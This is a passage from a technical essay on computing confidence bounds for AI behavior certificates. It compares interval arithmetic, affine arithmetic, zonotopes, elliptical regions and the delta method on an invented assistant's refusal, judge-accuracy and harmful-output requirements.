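Thomas and colleagues tested complete algorithms, including the training step. They used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0. They again used five definitions of fairness, and ran 250 trials at each sample size. Their algorithms returned an unfair model in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Two other algorithms designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each exceeded that rate under some definitions and sample sizes. "No Solution Found" counts as a success in these figures, so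 a low failure rate on small samples is partly due to the algorithm rarely returning a model.

The choice of interval can greatly change how much data is needed. In a simulation with invented job applicants, Thomas and colleagues limited the gap between two groups' average prediction errors to 0.1. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a model more than half the time, while the version with Student's t-test needed about 10,000. Both versions paired applicants from the two groups and bounded the average difference directly, without interval arithmetic, so the thirtyfold difference in data comes from the choice of interval alone.

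*Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, presents software that implements the method and demonstrates it on invented house prices in two zip codes. The constraint required predictions to be about equally accurate in both. The toolkit returned no models until it had about 1,000 data points. None of the models it returned broke the constraint, whereas ordinary linear regression broke it every time.

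These experiments support the claim that the method is valid. They provide much less evidence about how many acceptable models it rejects because of how it combines intervals. A worked example is more informative about that.

### Quantities that appear more than once

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a formula contains x − x. The result is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives a range from −1 (the lowest x minus the highest) to 1 (the highest minus the lowest). The range is too wide because the rule lets the two appearances of x take different values. This is called the dependency problem, and it can occur whenever a formula uses the same quantity more than once.

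R1 has the same problem because q0 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

Start with normal intervals, each with a failure probability of 0.05/6. They aren't strictly valid, but they are easy to recompute by hand:

- p lies between 0.915 and 0.945.
- q1 lies between 0.909 and 0.991.
- q0 lies between 0.783 and 0.917.

The addition and subtraction rules put the numerator between 0.698 and 0.862, and the denominator between 0.693 and 0.907. The division rule then gives a lower limit of 0.698/0.907 = 0.770 and an upper limit of 0.862/0.693 = 1.24. The lower limit is below the required 0.90, so R1 fails.

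But this calculation uses q0 = 0.783 in the numerator and q0 = 0.917 in the denominator, and no judge can have both. The lowest value that θ really reaches in the box occurs at p = 0.915, q0 = 0.783 and q1 = 0.991:

(0.915 + 0.783 − 1)/(0.783 + 0.991 − 1) = 0.698/0.774 = 0.902.

R1 narrowly passes. The basic rules put the lower limit 0.13 too low, which is almost twice the distance between the estimate of 0.975 and the exact minimum. Yet q0 has little influence on θ. With p and q1 at their worst values, moving q0 across its interval changes θ only from 0.902 to 0.917, because the numerator and denominator rise together.

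### Recovering the exact range

One way to find the exact minimum is to work out whether θ rises or falls as each quantity increases. If a formula only rises or only falls with each quantity, its lowest and highest values are at two opposite corners of the box. For R1, θ always rises with p and falls with q1 in this box, but whether it rises or falls with q0 depends on the sign of q1 − p, which is positive at some points in the box and negative at others. A program that checked the direction over the whole box would therefore stop without an answer.

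The certifier can find the bounds on θ by fixing p and q1 first, then q0. Whatever the value of q0, θ is lowest when p = 0.915 and q1 = 0.991. At those values q1 is larger than p, so θ rises with q0 and is lowest at q0 = 0.783. θ is highest when p = 0.945 and q1 = 0.909. There q1 is smaller than p, so θ falls as q0 rises, and the maximum, 1.05, also occurs at q0 = 0.783. Since θ is a rate and cannot exceed 1, the certifier can replace 1.05 with 1.

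There is also a shortcut for formulas like R1, where the numerator and denominator are both sums of base quantities and constants and the denominator stays positive throughout the box. Along any straight line in the box, such a ratio never switches between rising and falling, so its minimum and maximum must be at corners. With three quantities there are eight corners, and a program can evaluate all of them.

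Rewriting the formula can achieve the same result with the basic rules. All three versions below are algebraically identical, but the rules give them different lower limits:

| Version of θ | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1) | 0.770 |
| 1 − (q1 − p)/(q0 + q1 − 1) | 0.891 |
| 1/(1 + (q1 − p)/(p + q0 − 1)) | 0.902 |

In the second version, q0 appears once, but q1 now appears twice, and the limit is still slightly too low for R1. The third version repeats p but still gives the exact minimum, because the worst case uses the same value of p in both places. A low p makes q1 − p larger and p + q0 − 1 smaller, and both changes lower θ.

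For a verdict, the certifier doesn't even need a limit on θ. As long as q0 + q1 − 1 is positive, multiplying both sides of θ ≥ 0.90 by it and collecting terms gives an equivalent requirement:

p + 0.1·q0 − 0.9·q1 − 0.1 ≥ 0.

Each quantity now appears once, so the basic rules give the exact range. The lower limit, 0.0017, is above 0, so R1 passes. The certifier must also confirm that the denominator is positive, which it is because its interval starts at 0.693.

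When neither approach works for a formula, the certifier can cut the interval of the repeated quantity into pieces, apply the basic rules to each piece and take the lowest of the lower limits. This adds no failure probability, because if q0 lies in its original interval, it lies in one of the pieces. The lower limit for θ rises from 0.770 to 0.831 with two pieces, 0.887 with ten and 0.901 with 100. R1 needs about 70 equal pieces to pass. A program that halves only the pieces that fail needs about 30, because small pieces are needed mostly at the low end of q0's interval.

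Subdividing is slower than finding the minimum with a numerical optimiser, but its errors are on the safe side. If the program stops early, the limit is too low and the certifier may withhold a deserved certificate. An optimiser that stops early or reaches the wrong local minimum gives a minimum that is too high, so the certificate may be false.

The choice of interval still matters once the range is exact:

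| Intervals for p, q1 and q0 | Lower limit for θ, basic rules | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Normal approximation | 0.77 | 0.902 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.77 | 0.910 |

R1 therefore fails with Hoeffding intervals even under the best possible calculation, and with Clopper–Pearson intervals under the basic rules. It passes only with both improvements. Clopper–Pearson gives a better result than the normal approximation here because its upper limit for q1 is 0.982 instead of 0.991, and a high q1 lowers θ.

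Since R2 and R3 also pass with the Clopper–Pearson intervals, all three requirements hold everywhere in one valid box. The certifier can now certify the invented assistant at δ = 0.05.

### Denominators that reach zero

The division rule in the table applies only if the denominator's interval excludes zero. If y can be arbitrarily close to zero on both sides, x/y can be arbitrarily large in either direction, and Giguere's interface returns the whole number line, which is a valid bound but gives no information about x/y.

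This can easily happen with a weak judge. Suppose the judge recognises 60% of compliant answers and 60% of violations, and the tester measured each rate on 150 labelled cases. The estimate of q0 + q1 − 1 is 0.20, but its interval runs from −0.01 to 0.41. If the judge also approves 60% of 2,000 test answers, the estimate of θ is 1, but its interval includes every value from 0 to 1.

If the denominator's interval starts at zero and the numerator is positive, the quotient still has a finite lower limit, because it is smallest when the denominator is largest. If the interval crosses zero, the certifier can use the equation behind the formula, in which the numerator p + q0 − 1 equals θ times the denominator. Since θ can't be negative and the numerator in this example lies between 0.066 and 0.334, the denominator must be positive, and the certifier can discard the negative part of the interval.

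The basic rules then give a lower limit of 0.16 for θ, and the exact minimum is 0.33, both far below 0.90. A more careful calculation makes the limit finite, but it can't make up for how little information the judge's verdicts contain.

### The cost of using a box

Computing the exact range removes the looseness that comes from repeated quantities, but not the looseness that comes from the box itself. The minimum of 0.902 occurs when p and q0 are at the bottom of their intervals and q1 is at the top. Each of those three bounds fails with a probability of about 0.004. If the estimates are independent, the chance that all three fail together is about 7 in 100 million.

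Independent errors usually cancel in part. The standard approximation adds their variances, and with the same multiplier of 2.64 it gives a margin of about 0.053 below the estimate of θ, compared with 0.073 at the worst corner of the box. The certifier still has to account for that corner, since the guarantee covers the whole box. Rewriting the formula or subdividing the box won't help, because these methods only find the true minimum over the box more accurately. A better limit requires a region of a different shape or a bound computed for θ directly.

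In Giguere's results, both kinds of interval gave loose limits for equalised odds, a definition of fairness that adds the gap between two groups' false-positive rates to the gap between their false-negative rates. The limits are loose because the intervals are wide, with 1,000 people divided among four rates, and because the worst case assumes all four rates are at their worst ends at once. Giguere attributes such looseness partly to wide intervals and partly to interval arithmetic. But this formula uses each of its four rates only once, so the basic rules already give its exact range over the box, and subdividing the box would not tighten the limits.

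Sometimes a box contains impossible points because the user has treated one quantity as two. Giguere's example is a formula that adds the average of a score to the average of the same score with its sign reversed. The sum is always 0, but if the first average lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic puts the sum between −0.2 and 0.2. A specification could create the same problem by listing a refusal rate and an answer rate as separate base quantities when every response is one or the other. The problem arises because one true value determines the other, though Giguere describes such quantities as correlated. Writing the answer rate as 1 minus the refusal rate leaves a single repeated quantity, which the exact range can handle, and one fewer quantity then needs a share of the error allowance.

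These distinctions help with a dispute about whether interval methods are too loose for proofs of AI safety. Critics say interval bounds become very wide on complicated functions. Defenders reply that this depends on the implementation, since software can track how intermediate results are related, as affine arithmetic does, or split the inputs and bound each part. The critics answer that tracking every relation could take exponentially long.

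The defenders are mostly right about behavior specifications. R1 has three base quantities, and checking eight corners removes all the looseness from repetition. The critics' point is much stronger when someone carries intervals through a neural network, where a single input feeds a huge number of operations. Even ten repeated quantities, each cut into 70 pieces, would produce about 3 × 10^18 small boxes. A certifier who works from test data avoids this problem by running the model and counting its answers, so only the short formula at the end handles intervals. However, the defenders' reply covers only the looseness from repeated quantities, and even a perfect implementation would still have to allow for the worst corner of the box.

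## Tracking shared errors with affine arithmetic

An interval records the size of a number's uncertainty but not its source. Interval arithmetic therefore let q0 take two values at once in R1 and put the lower limit for θ at 0.770 instead of 0.902. Affine arithmetic also records the source of each error, so an error that appears twice in a formula can cancel. For R1 this removes nine tenths of the looseness, and a small change to the calculation removes the rest.

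### Affine forms

An affine form writes an uncertain quantity as

x = x0 + x1·e1 + x2·e2 + … + xk·ek.

Here x0 is a central value. Each error symbol e stands for one source of uncertainty and has an unknown value between −1 and 1. The absolute value of its coefficient is the furthest that this source can move x. x therefore lies between x0 minus the sum of these absolute values and x0 plus that sum. An interval from a to b can be converted to this form by using its midpoint as the central value and half its width as the coefficient of a new symbol.

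Different quantities can share a symbol. Adding two forms means adding their central values and adding the coefficients of each symbol. Multiplying a form by a constant means multiplying every term by it. Both operations are exact. If x = 0.5 + 0.5·e1, then x − x has a central value and coefficient of 0, so it is exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

*An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003) states the guarantee that a single assignment of values to the symbols makes every form equal to the true value of its quantity. If the confidence box contains the true values, such an assignment exists at the start, and each rule preserves it. Like interval arithmetic, affine arithmetic uses none of the error allowance.

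With the normal intervals from the six-way split, the three quantities in R1 become:

- p = 0.93 + 0.015·e1
- q1 = 0.95 + 0.0407·e2
- q0 = 0.85 + 0.0666·e3

The two halves of the formula for θ are sums, so their forms are exact:

- numerator: p + q0 − 1 = 0.78 + 0.015·e1 + 0.0666·e3
- denominator: q0 + q1 − 1 = 0.80 + 0.0407·e2 + 0.0666·e3

The numerator and denominator both contain e3 with the same coefficient, so they rise and fall together when q0 changes. If we plot one against the other, their possible values fill a hexagon. It covers about half of the rectangle that the two separate intervals allow, and it excludes the corner that gives the limit of 0.770. This kind of shape is called a zonotope. It is always symmetric about its centre, and in two dimensions it has two parallel sides for each error symbol.

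### Products and quotients

A product of two affine forms isn't an affine form, because it contains terms such as e1·e3. Write the factors as x0 + A and y0 + B, where A and B are the uncertain parts. Then

(x0 + A)(y0 + B) = x0·y0 + x0·B + y0·A + A·B.

Everything except A·B is already affine. If A is at most r in size and B is at most s, then A·B is at most rs in size, so the software replaces it with a new error symbol whose coefficient is rs. It handles any nonlinear operation the same way, by choosing a linear approximation and adding a new symbol large enough to cover the approximation's worst error. The method loses information because later steps treat the new symbol as unrelated to the old ones, even though it depends on them.

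The loss shrinks quickly as the inputs become more certain. Stolfi and de Figueiredo use x(10 − x) as an example. If x lies between 3 and 5, the exact range is 21 to 25, but interval arithmetic gives 15 to 35, which is five times as wide. If x lies between 3.9 and 4.1, the interval arithmetic range is still five times as wide as the exact one. The product rule above gives a range 1.5 times as wide as the exact one in the first case and 1.05 times as wide in the second, because the term it approximates shrinks with the square of the uncertainty.

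Stolfi and de Figueiredo also multiply 30 − 4·e1 + 2·e2 by 20 + 3·e1 + e3. Affine arithmetic gives a range of 496 to 704, and interval arithmetic gives 384 to 864. The exact range is 512 to 675, so these ranges are about 1.3 and 2.9 times as wide as it is. Stolfi and de Figueiredo report ratios of 1.42 and 3.26 because they put the exact range at 528 to 675, but setting e1, e2 and e3 to −1 gives 32 × 16 = 512.

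### R1 in affine arithmetic

To divide, the software multiplies the numerator by 1/denominator, which first needs a linear approximation. The denominator lies between 0.693 and 0.907. For 1/y with y between a and b, the straight line with the smallest maximum error has slope −1/(ab). Here that line is 2.534 − 1.591·y, and it is never off by more than 0.0115. Substituting the denominator for y gives

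1/denominator = 1.261 − 0.065·e2 − 0.106·e3 + 0.0115·e4,

where e4 covers the approximation error. Multiplying by the numerator gives

θ = 0.984 + 0.019·e1 − 0.051·e2 + 0.001·e3 + 0.009·e4 + 0.015·e5,

where e5 covers the term A·B.

The coefficient of e3 is 0.001 because the two effects of the uncertainty in q0 nearly cancel. The uncertainty could raise θ by 0.084 through the numerator, but it would at the same time lower θ by 0.083 through the denominator. The coefficients add up to 0.095, so the lower limit for θ is 0.889.

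| Calculation | Range for θ | Width relative to the exact range |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.770 to 1.24 | 3.2 |
| Affine arithmetic | 0.889 to 1.08 | 1.3 |
| Exact range over the box | 0.902 to 1.05 | 1 |

R1 requires 0.90, so it still fails, by about 0.01. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, the affine limit is 0.895, which also fails, although the exact minimum of 0.910 meets the requirement.

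All of the remaining looseness comes from the division, which the certifier can avoid, as in the previous section, by checking that numerator − 0.9 × denominator ≥ 0. In affine arithmetic the left side is

0.06 + 0.015·e1 − 0.0366·e2 + 0.0067·e3.

Its lowest value is 0.0017, the same as after collecting terms by hand, so R1 passes. Interval arithmetic applied to the uncollected expression gives a lowest value of −0.118, because it again uses two different values of q0. Affine arithmetic collects the terms automatically, so software can check any limit on a ratio of two sums exactly, without anyone rearranging the formula.

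For formulas that are harder to rearrange, more data soon makes the approximation good enough. Quadrupling the number of answers and labelled cases, at the same observed rates, would halve the width of every interval for R1. Affine arithmetic on the formula with the division would then give a lower limit of 0.936, close to the exact 0.939. Interval arithmetic would give 0.866, so R1 would still fail under that method.

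### Where it gains nothing, and where it loses

R2 contains u and v once each. The Clopper–Pearson intervals give u = 0.061 + 0.014·e6 and v = 0.0465 + 0.0125·e7, so u − v lies between −0.012 and 0.041. Interval arithmetic gives the same bounds, because u and v share no error symbol that could cancel.

Affine arithmetic can give a tighter bound on the gap in R2 if the two measurements share an error. Suppose a judge labels the refusals and overstates the refusal rate by the same unknown amount in both languages, between 0 and 0.02. Computing a corrected interval for each language and then subtracting would put the largest gap at 0.061, and R2 would fail. Affine arithmetic represents the overstatement as one shared symbol, which cancels in the subtraction, so the largest gap stays at 0.041 and R2 passes. This depends on the overstatement being equal in both languages, which a certifier would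 have to check.

Affine arithmetic also can't give bounds narrower than the exact range over the box. Each symbol may take any value between −1 and 1 regardless of the others, and an affine form doesn't record how unlikely the worst corner is.

Affine arithmetic can give a wider range for a product than interval arithmetic does. Suppose a specification multiplies two unrelated rates: the share of users who ask for something dangerous, and the share of those requests that the assistant fulfils. If each lies between 0 and 0.2, interval arithmetic correctly puts the product between 0 and 0.04. In affine arithmetic, each rate is written as 0.1 plus 0.1 times its own symbol. Their product has a central value of 0.01 and three coefficients of 0.01, so its range is −0.02 to 0.04, which includes negative values that a product of two rates cannot take. Goubault and Putot (2008), in *Perturbed affine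 arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis*, prove that the affine range of a sum always lies within the interval result, but for products they prove only that the affine range contains every true value.

R1 has the same problem. If q0 were known to be 0.783, no important quantity would repeat. Interval arithmetic would then give the exact minimum of 0.902, while affine arithmetic with the division would give 0.897. Splitting q0's range into small pieces therefore eventually certifies R1 in interval arithmetic, but never with this affine division.

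The simplest remedy is to run both calculations and keep the higher of the two lower limits. Both ranges contain the true value whenever the box does, so this uses none of the error allowance.

The choice of linear approximation also affects the bounds. INTLAB's *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package*, the guide to a MATLAB toolbox, covers two modes. Chebyshev mode uses the line with the smallest maximum error, as in the calculation above. Min-Range mode allows a larger error but never widens the range of the operation itself. For R1, Min-Range gives a lower limit of 0.868, so Chebyshev is better here, but Min-Range can be better for other formulas.

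### Random error symbols

If the error symbols are random and independent, they are unlikely to all reach their worst values at once. Two papers that share some authors add this information to affine forms.

In *A generalization of p-boxes to affine arithmetic*, Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues (2011) attach a probability box to each error symbol. A probability box is a pair of curves that enclose an unknown cumulative distribution, so it can express partial knowledge, such as "between 20% and 40% of the values are below zero". Some symbols come from inputs and are independent of one another. Others come from approximating products, and their relation to the rest is unknown. To find a result's distribution, the software first adds the independent symbols as independent random quantities, then adds the others assuming the least favourable dependence.

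Their main example is a signal-processing filter that computes each output from the two previous outputs and three random inputs. In simulation, the output after 15 steps stayed between −3.25 and 3.25. Probability boxes without affine forms could only bound it between about −233,000 and 233,000, because they didn't track how successive outputs are related. The researchers measured precision as the average width of the intervals that make up the final probability box. This width was 1.2 with affine forms and about 11,000 without them after 10 steps, and 0.5 and about 18 million after 20 steps. For the much shorter formula x·y − x, affine forms only roughly halved the width, from 1.39 to 0.65 at the coarsest setting and from 1.11 to 0.50 at the finest.

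Adding many probability boxes is slow. Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertainty Propagation using Probabilistic Affine Forms and Concentration of Measure Inequalities*, replace that step with a formula. They keep the range, mean and variance of each symbol and apply a concentration inequality, which limits how often a sum of random terms strays far from its mean. For independent terms, Bernstein's inequality gives

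P(sum − mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2V + (2/3)·M·t)),

where V is the sum of the variances and M is the furthest any single term can be from its own mean.

One test of this method used a robot arm that makes 1,000 moves, each with a small random error in distance and angle. The final position depends on about 6,900 error symbols, and its worst-case range is 210.5 to 324.3. The mean is at most 268.9, V is at most 0.23 and M is about 0.10, so the probability of reaching 272 or more is at most 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. None of 100,000 simulations reached 272, but simulations alone could not have established such a small probability. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the ranges of the terms, gives an upper bound of 0.32 on the same probability.

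The method needs many independent terms. In one test case, a polynomial in only two random quantities, it could only show that the probability of a result of 1.13 or lower was at most 0.5. An older method that cuts the inputs into small pieces lowered this bound to 0.05, but took nearly 100 seconds instead of a hundredth of a second. In a model of tumour growth, all the error symbols depended on one another, and the best bound on the chance of a large tumour was about 0.4.

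### Independent errors in test data

Like the two-variable polynomial, R1 has few base quantities, just three. But each estimate is an average of hundreds or thousands of scores, and the certifier can give each score its own error symbol. The certifier can safely treat only these per-score symbols as random. A confidence interval doesn't give the probability of each point inside it, so treating e1, e2 and e3 as random would require assuming a distribution for them, much like a Bayesian prior.

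In the version of R1 without division, p + 0.1·q0 − 0.9·q1 − 0.1 ≥ 0, the left side is estimated at 0.06. The error in this estimate is a weighted sum over 2,400 scores. In the six-way split, p, q0 and q1 together receive 0.025 of the error allowance. If all of it is used on the sum, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.092. With the same allowance, the worst corner of the box of Hoeffding intervals gives a margin of 0.154. Both margins are larger than 0.06, so R1 fails either way, but treating the scores as independent reduces the margin by 40%.

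Bernstein's inequality would give a margin of 0.047, small enough to pass, if the certifier knew the variances of the scores. In the robot-arm example, the variances are easy to calculate because the program specifies the distribution of every random input. But a certifier has to estimate the variances of the scores from the test data, and a valid bound must also allow for the error in that estimate.

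All of this requires independent scores. In the running example, the 2,000 answers behind p, the 200 labelled compliant answers and the 200 labelled violations are separate samples, so their errors are independent if the tester drew each sample independently. Several common test designs break this:

- One set of answers supplies two base quantities, such as the judge's approval rate and the harmful-output rate.
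- The prompts in one language are translations of the prompts in the other.
- The tester collects several answers to each prompt, or writes many prompts from one template.

Bouissou and colleagues record which symbols have a common source, group them, and treat each group's total as one random term, independent of the other groups. The 6,900 symbols in the robot example form about 3,000 groups. A certifier can likewise treat a prompt and its translation as one term, and all the answers to one template as another. The certificate then depends on the number of groups, which may be far smaller than the number of answers.

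If the human labellers misread a certain kind of answer every time, the error doesn't average out over 200 cases, and no concentration inequality applies to it. The certifier can still include it as an ordinary error symbol that may take its worst value, if there is a defensible limit on its size.

### Measured gains in rounding error

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so long calculations accumulate rounding errors. Researchers have used affine forms with probabilities to bound these errors, and recent measurements compare the resulting bounds with worst-case bounds. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (Tao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests two tools that use affine arithmetic, PAF and PrAn, alongside its own tool, ProbTaylor. ProbTaylor applies a concentration inequality to a Taylor expansion rather than using affine arithmetic. All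 three tools compute a threshold that the rounding error stays below with 99% probability.

On 24 formulas with normally distributed inputs, ProbTaylor's thresholds ranged from 0.11% to about 1,300% of the worst-case bound from a fourth tool, FPTaylor, and exceeded that bound on seven formulas. A threshold above the worst-case bound is still correct but adds no information, so the worst-case bound is the better one to use.

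Tao and colleagues also report ProbTaylor's thresholds as a percentage of those from the other two tools, so we can calculate how the affine tools compare with the worst case. PAF's thresholds were below 5% of the worst-case bound on seven of the 24 formulas and above 90% of it on eight. PrAn's were above the worst-case bound on at least 20, which suggests that it lost more by propagating errors loosely than it gained from using probabilities. The gains were largest for formulas where only very improbable inputs cause large errors. PAF was slow, often taking more than an hour on a single formula.

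### Intervals and zonotopes in neural networks

The same contrast appears in neural-network verification, which bounds what a network can output for any input in a given region. These bounds hold with certainty for every input in the region. They don't use a test sample, so they don't account for sampling error or measure how often an assistant misbehaves on prompts from a distribution.

Each layer of a network reuses the results of the one before, so one input affects the output through many paths. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a sequence of affine forms that share the same error terms. Layers that only add and scale are exact. The difficulty is the step between them, which in many networks replaces negative values with zero. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*,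 give the standard rule. If the value x before this step lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the result is

λ·x + μ + μ·e, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

and e is a new error symbol. For example, if x runs from −1 to 3, then λ is 0.75 and μ is 0.375, and the result runs from −0.75 to 3. The true output can't be negative, so an interval from 0 to 3 would be tighter at this step. The zonotope is useful because it preserves the link to x for later layers.

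Debbas and colleagues bounded how much compressing a network by rounding its numbers can change its output. They compared zonotopes with an existing method that carries symbolic linear bounds through the network. Plain zonotopes were nearly 300 times faster on average. Adding constraints that rule out impossible values, such as the negative ones above, made the bounds 70–85% narrower than the existing method's for the two smallest input regions. For larger regions, the existing method's bounds were narrower.

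Zonotopes don't always give tighter bounds than intervals. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) divided the size of each bound by the range of outputs they found by sampling. For networks with four layers, the ratio was 1.16 with zonotopes and 1.17 with intervals. For networks with eight layers, it was 1.44 with zonotopes and 1.05 with intervals. But they built these networks as the difference of two parts that can only rise as their inputs rise. No errors cancel inside each part, so interval arithmetic loses nothing until the final subtraction.

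In networks without that restriction, the looseness of zonotopes grew from 1.08 with two layers to 1.38 with eight, because every layer adds new approximation errors. It also grew from 1.65 with two inputs to 1.77 with 20 and 360 with 100. A short formula such as R1 contains only one division, so few of these errors can accumulate.

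## Joint confidence regions and direct bounds on a formula

Affine arithmetic still allows for the worst corner of the confidence box. A certifier can avoid this by using a confidence region without corners or by bounding the error of the formula itself. Bounding the formula directly usually gives a tighter limit, and for R1 it raises the lower limit on θ from 0.910 to about 0.94. But most direct methods rely on large-sample approximations, which are unreliable for small samples, weak judges and some formulas.

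### Elliptical regions

The standardised error of an estimate is the estimate minus the true value, divided by the standard error. In large samples it is approximately standard normal. An elliptical region contains every combination of values for which the squared standardised errors sum to at most r². For six independent estimates, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom. It stays below 12.59 in 95% of samples, so a 95% region has r = √12.59 ≈ 3.55.

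If the estimates are correlated, the condition becomes

(x − x̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̂) ≤ r²,

where x is a possible list of true values, x̂ is the list of estimates and Σ is their covariance matrix. Correlation tilts the ellipse, so the region excludes combinations of errors that the data make unlikely.

To bound a formula, the certifier finds its lowest and highest values in the region. This is simple for a weighted sum with weights a₁, a₂ and so on. If the estimates are independent and zᵢ is the standardised error of estimate i, the error in the sum is a₁s₁z₁ + a₂s₂z₂ + …, where sᵢ is the standard error. The zᵢ lie in a ball of radius r, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this error is at most

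r · √(a₁²s₁² + a₂²s₂² + …).

The square root is the standard error of the weighted sum. An ellipse for six quantities therefore allows an error of up to 3.55 standard errors in any weighted sum. Finding bounds for other formulas may need a numerical search.

As with a box, if the region contains the true values, the formula's true value lies between the two extremes. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *PICProp*, apply this idea to differential equations with noisy boundary measurements. They build a region for the true boundary values, then find the lowest and highest solution at each point. They prove that these limits hold at all points at once with at least the region's confidence.

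Shen and colleagues use a chi-squared region when the noise level is known and Hotelling's version, which is larger, when it has to be estimated. With five measurements of two quantities, the 95% radius is 2.4 standard errors if the noise level is known and 5.0 estimated standard errors if it isn't.

The next table compares the ellipse with a Bonferroni box, which divides the error allowance equally among the estimates, and with a direct bound on the formula. It assumes six independent estimates, each with standard error s, and gives half-widths at 95% confidence.

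| Formula | Ellipse | Bonferroni box | Direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the six quantities | 3.55s | 2.64s | 1.96s |
| Sum of all six | 8.7s | 15.8s | 4.8s |

The ellipse gives a wider bound than the box for a single quantity because it allows one estimate to have all of the error if the other five have none. It gives a narrower bound for the sum because it doesn't allow all six errors to be large at once. The sum has a standard error of √6 · s = 2.45s, so the ellipse gives a margin of 3.55 × 2.45s = 8.7s, while the box gives 6 × 2.64s = 15.8s. The direct bound is tighter than both because it has to cover only one number.

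The volume of a confidence region is a poor guide to its usefulness. *(Visualizing) Plausible Treatment Effect Paths* (2025) compares the volumes of an ellipse and a box with equal coverage as the number of estimates grows. The ellipse has about half the volume of the box for six independent estimates, and about 0.6% for 20. Yet the box gives tighter limits on each quantity, because its extra volume is mostly near the corners.

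In the running example, the two shapes perform about equally well. With normal approximations throughout, the lower limit on θ is 0.907 over the ellipse and 0.902 over the box. The upper limit on the refusal gap is 0.040 over the ellipse and 0.041 over the box. The ellipse is worse for R3, which contains only one quantity. The upper limit on the harmful-output rate is 0.018 over the ellipse and 0.016 over the box.

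### The delta method

The delta method is the standard way to bound a formula directly. Close to the true values, a smooth formula f is almost a straight-line function of its inputs, so

error in f ≈ f₁ · (error in x₁) + f₂ · (error in x₂) + …,

where fᵢ is the derivative of f with respect to xᵢ. If the estimates are independent, the variance of this sum is

f₁²s₁² + f₂²s₂² + …

Each pair of correlated estimates adds 2·fᵢ·fⱼ·cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) to the variance of f. The square root of the total variance is the standard error of f, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

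For R1, write J for q0 + q1 − 1. The derivatives of θ are:

- with respect to p: 1/J = 1.25
- with respect to q0: (1 − θ)/J = 0.03
- with respect to q1: −θ/J = −1.22

The derivative with respect to q0 is small because its two effects nearly cancel, as they did in affine arithmetic, so repeated quantities don't make the bound looser.

The standard errors of p, q0 and q1 are 0.0057, 0.0252 and 0.0154. Multiplying each by the corresponding derivative of θ, squaring and adding gives a variance of 0.000404 for θ, or a standard error of 0.0201. The lower limit is 0.975 − 1.96 × 0.0201 = 0.936. About 87% of the variance comes from q1, which the certifier estimated from only 200 labelled compliant answers, so more test answers would barely improve the limit.

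For R2, the standard error of u − v is √(0.0000282 + 0.0000215) = 0.0070. The interval for u − v runs from 0.001 to 0.029, so the upper bound on the gap is 0.029.

| Method, with normal approximations | R1: lower limit | R2: upper limit | R3: upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box for all six quantities | 0.902 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Ellipse for all six quantities | 0.907 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| Delta method, δ = 0.05/3 each | 0.927 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
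| Delta method, δ = 0.05 each | 0.936 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Part of the improvement in the last row comes from a larger error allowance. The box gives each base quantity a sixth of 0.05, whereas the last row gives each requirement the full 0.05. The three limits in the third row hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, as they do for the box, and are still tighter than the limits from either region.

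### Testing both languages on matched prompts

The running example uses separate prompts for the two languages. If the tester instead translated each prompt and asked it in both languages, the two refusal rates would probably be correlated, because some prompts tend to cause refusals in any language. The delta method can use this correlation, but a box can't.

Suppose the counts stay at 120 and 90 refusals, and the assistant refuses 70 of the prompts in both languages. Then it refuses 50 prompts only in the first language and 20 only in the second. The other 1,930 prompts get the same treatment in both and contribute nothing to the gap. The variance of the gap between the two estimated rates is

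(70/2,000 − 0.015²)/2,000 = 0.0000174,

which gives a standard error of 0.0042 and an upper limit of 0.023. With separate prompts, the tester would need about 5,700 in each language to get the same standard error. A box built from the separate intervals for u and v would still put the upper limit at 0.041.

The same reasoning applies when one set of answers supplies two base quantities, such as the judge's approval rate and the harmful-output rate. The covariance between two rates is the share of answers that count toward both minus the product of the rates, all divided by n. When the covariance is positive, leaving it out makes the interval for a difference too wide and the interval for a sum too narrow.

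### Many formulas at once

One ellipse provides limits for any number of formulas at once, but direct bounds have to split the error allowance among the formulas if all the bounds must hold together. With six base quantities and an equal split, direct bounds are narrower than the ellipse's limits for up to about 130 formulas.

Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2017), in *Simultaneous Confidence Bands*, compare such methods in large samples. They find that bounding formulas by their extremes over an ellipse can be better than dividing the allowance among direct bounds only if there are fewer than ten base quantities or thousands of formulas. They recommend the sup-t band over both methods because it accounts for correlation while still being a box.

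The sup-t band gives every formula the same number of standard errors, c, and sets c as low as possible while keeping the intended joint coverage:

1. Use the delta method to calculate the covariance matrix of the formulas.
2. Draw many random error vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance matrix.
3. For each vector, divide every error by its standard error and record the largest absolute value.
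4. Set c to the value that 95% of these maxima don't exceed.

If the errors are perfectly correlated, c is 1.96, as for a single formula. If they are independent, c equals the Šidák value, and the band is barely narrower than with Bonferroni. The three formulas in the running example have independent errors because they come from separate data.

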